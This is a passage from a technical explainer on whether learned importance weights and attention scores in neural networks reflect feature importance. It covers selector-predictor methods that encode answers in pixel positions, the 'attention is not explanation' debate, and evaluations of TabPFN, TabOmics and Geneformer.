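Importance weights that vary from case to case can contain information about the case, as INVASE's zeros did when they revealed whether $X_{11}$ was positive. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that such weights can even contain the answer. They studied methods that train two networks together, a selector that chooses a few features for each case and a predictor that sees only those features. One of these methods, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy when the selector could choose only one pixel per image.

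A single pixel doesn't contain nearly enough information for that. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit and select one pixel position for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. The predictor only has to learn which position stands for which digit. The two networks develop this code because they share one loss, which rewards correct predictions however the information reaches the predictor.

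Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy when the features fully determine the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises each additional feature. Under these conditions, the optimal selector never chooses more than one feature per case. The chosen feature need not have any separating power, since its position is enough to identify the class.

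Retraining does not necessarily reveal that a selector has encoded the answer in its choice of features. A common test hides the features that the selector did not choose and trains a new predictor on the result. The new predictor can learn the same code from the positions of the visible features, so its accuracy would seem to confirm the selection. Removing a feature from every case, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the pattern of missing features is always the same and contains no information about any particular case. For the same reason, a gate with fixed weights can't encode the answer.

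To evaluate selections that vary between cases, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a predictor that they train on randomly masked cases. Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible, regardless of the case, so EVAL-X cannot learn to infer the class from which features are visible. They then give EVAL-X the features that the selector chose. If EVAL-X predicts poorly from them, the original accuracy must have come from something other than the values of those features.

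This test may be unreliable for very small selections. Random masks on an image of 784 pixels leave about 392 visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X is practically never trained on images with only one visible pixel. A poor prediction from one pixel could mean that the pixel is uninformative or that EVAL-X has not learned to predict from single pixels.

### The dispute over attention

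Many neural networks use attention, in which softmax weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Language researchers have long disagreed about whether these weights show which words matter. Jain and Wallace started the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), their main findings were that attention weights tended not to correlate with feature importance and that a model could make the same predictions with completely different weights. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) reports that Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, found that higher weights sometimes went with a larger effect on the prediction, but not always.

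Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does just as well, the task doesn't need attention, and finding other weights that also work proves little. The second measures how much the weights vary between training runs. The third freezes the learned weights and uses them in a simpler model that processes each word separately. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that this model did better with the frozen weights than with weights it learned itself, so the frozen weights contained information that was useful outside the original network. The fourth trains a whole model to make similar predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter could find such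 weights, but they did badly in the simpler model.

The first two tests help judge the EEG gate. Its rankings were consistent over the nine repetitions, but the network did equally well without a gate, so little in training would have given the weights a particular meaning. *Explainable Deep Learning* describes a study in which attention weights were not interpretable when the input was a single sequence, because they then worked as a gate.

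The same issue arises with tabular data. Arık and Pfister present TabNet's masks as a measure of how much each feature contributes to the trained model. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a comparison on the Adult data set, which contains census records for predicting who has a high income. In that comparison, learned masks and attention scores barely agreed with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only a model's outputs. The rank correlation was 0.07 for TabNet and between −0.04 and 0.01 for the attention scores of two other networks.

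These low correlations don't prove the masks are wrong. The comparison ranked the features separately for each person, and SHAP measures how far a feature moves the prediction away from the average prediction. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of age is the coefficient of age times the difference between the person's age and the average age, so it is zero for a person of average age, however important age is to the model. An importance weight needn't be zero for that person, so the two rankings can differ even if both are correct. In a retraining test on the same data, removing the features with the lowest weights first did less harm with TabNet's masks than with the attention scores.

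### Attention in TabPFN

The most favourable evidence comes from TabPFN, a network trained on a huge collection of artificial tables. It can classify the rows of a new table in a single pass, using the labelled rows as examples, without further training. Its attention scores are softmax weights on features, and people read them as importance, but they are not importance weights in the strict sense because they are not trained on the new table.

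Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on artificial tables with 1,500 labelled rows and two informative features, adding random features to raise the total from 4 to 512. The two informative features always received the most attention. They also ranked near the top when up to 35% of the labels were wrong.

The ranking became less reliable when Hu and Ghelichi added redundant features. They kept the total at 512 features and replaced between 1 and 128 of the random ones with non-linear functions of the two informative features. TabPFN's AUC remained high, but attention shifted towards the new features, and in some tables one of the two informative features dropped out of the top two. With eight redundant features, SHAP also ranked one of the informative features below second place. Hu and Ghelichi conclude that the way a model reaches its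 predictions can change without a visible change in accuracy. The shift isn't necessarily an error, because a function of both informative features could separate the classes better than either does alone, although a function of only one can't contain more information about the class than that feature does.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) removed the network's internal representation of one feature at a time, instead of reading its attention, in a task with the formula $y=ab+c$. At the most sensitive layer, this lowered a prediction of 4.117 by 37% for $a$, 39% for $b$ and 1% for $c$. Like setting a gate to zero, this test shows how much the trained network relies on each feature, but not how well a network could predict if it never had that feature.

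Two related models apply the same idea to tables with many more features. *TabPFN-Wide* found that its model's attention scores identified the informative features in artificial data about as well as random forests did. *TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with its own model and up to 30,000 features, of which 3, 5 or 7 were informative. The probability that a randomly chosen informative feature scored above a randomly chosen noise feature was between 0.826 and 0.859 at every width. For random forests, it fell from 0.728 to 0.532 as the number of features grew.

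With 30,000 features, a probability of 0.85 still means that an informative feature has about 4,500 noise features ranked above it on average. Some informative features are easier to find than others, so some may rank near the top and others very low. The models had only 50 labelled cases to learn from, and none of the tables contained redundant features.

López-García and colleagues found that a model can place high attention on informative features and still predict poorly. With 30,000 features, TabPFN-Wide's attention still identified informative features about as well as TabOmics did, but TabPFN-Wide's predictions were no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.484.

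They also tested the rankings on eight real data sets for identifying tumour types from the activity of more than 12,000 genes. For each ranking, they trained a simple classifier on the top genes and measured its AUC on new patients. The last column shows roughly how many of the top 100 genes stayed the same when the training patients changed, calculated from their measure of overlap.

| Ranking | AUC, top 10 genes | AUC, top 50 genes | Shared genes in the top 100 |
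|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics attention | 0.926 | 0.955 | 51 |
| TabPFN-Wide attention | 0.929 | 0.956 | 55 |
| Random forest | 0.920 | 0.949 | 25 |
| Each gene tested separately | 0.897 | 0.927 | 76 |
| Random choice | 0.782 | 0.884 | – |

A classifier that used all the genes had an AUC of 0.953, so the 50 genes with the most attention were enough for prediction. Only about a quarter of the random forest's top 100 stayed the same between training sets, yet its genes predicted almost as well. Many different sets of genes evidently contain the same information, so training a new classifier on the top genes can't show which set is more important. Testing each gene separately gave the most stable list but the worst predictions of the four methods, probably because its top genes contain overlapping information.

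The rankings can be partly checked on two of the data sets, because doctors define the breast cancer types by the activity of 50 particular genes. TabOmics placed an average of 4.8 of these genes in its top ten on one data set and 4.2 on the other, compared with about 0.03 and 0.02 expected by chance.

### A comparison with simple baselines

Agreement with known biology can still be misleading if a much simpler score agrees with it equally well. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested Geneformer, a network trained on the gene activity of 30 million cells. Researchers have read the attention between two genes in such networks as a sign that one regulates the other.

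Kendiukhov used 280 experiments, each suppressing one gene in a human cell line, and tried to predict which other genes would change. Attention between the suppressed gene and another gene predicted these changes with an AUC of 0.704, about the same as the correlation between the two genes' activity levels (0.703). The other gene's variance, which doesn't depend on which gene was suppressed, had an AUC of 0.881. A model that combined variance with two other simple statistics reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

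In a second type of cell, attention did better than correlation (0.747 against 0.658), so it doesn't always reproduce correlation. But it again added almost nothing to the simple statistics, raising their AUC of 0.942 by 0.0001.

Kendiukhov then switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, the units that each compute a set of attention weights, and found that the heads that best matched known regulatory links were not the ones that mattered most for this prediction. Switching off the 50 best-matching heads lowered the AUC from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697.

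These scores describe pairs of genes rather than the importance of single features for a class, so they are not direct evidence about gates. A similar comparison could test whether gates' importance weights predict the losses from retraining ablation any better than each feature's AUC does. Kendiukhov could not confirm that the tests behind the negative result would detect a true regulatory signal if attention contained one, because no complete map of which genes regulate which exists at this scale.
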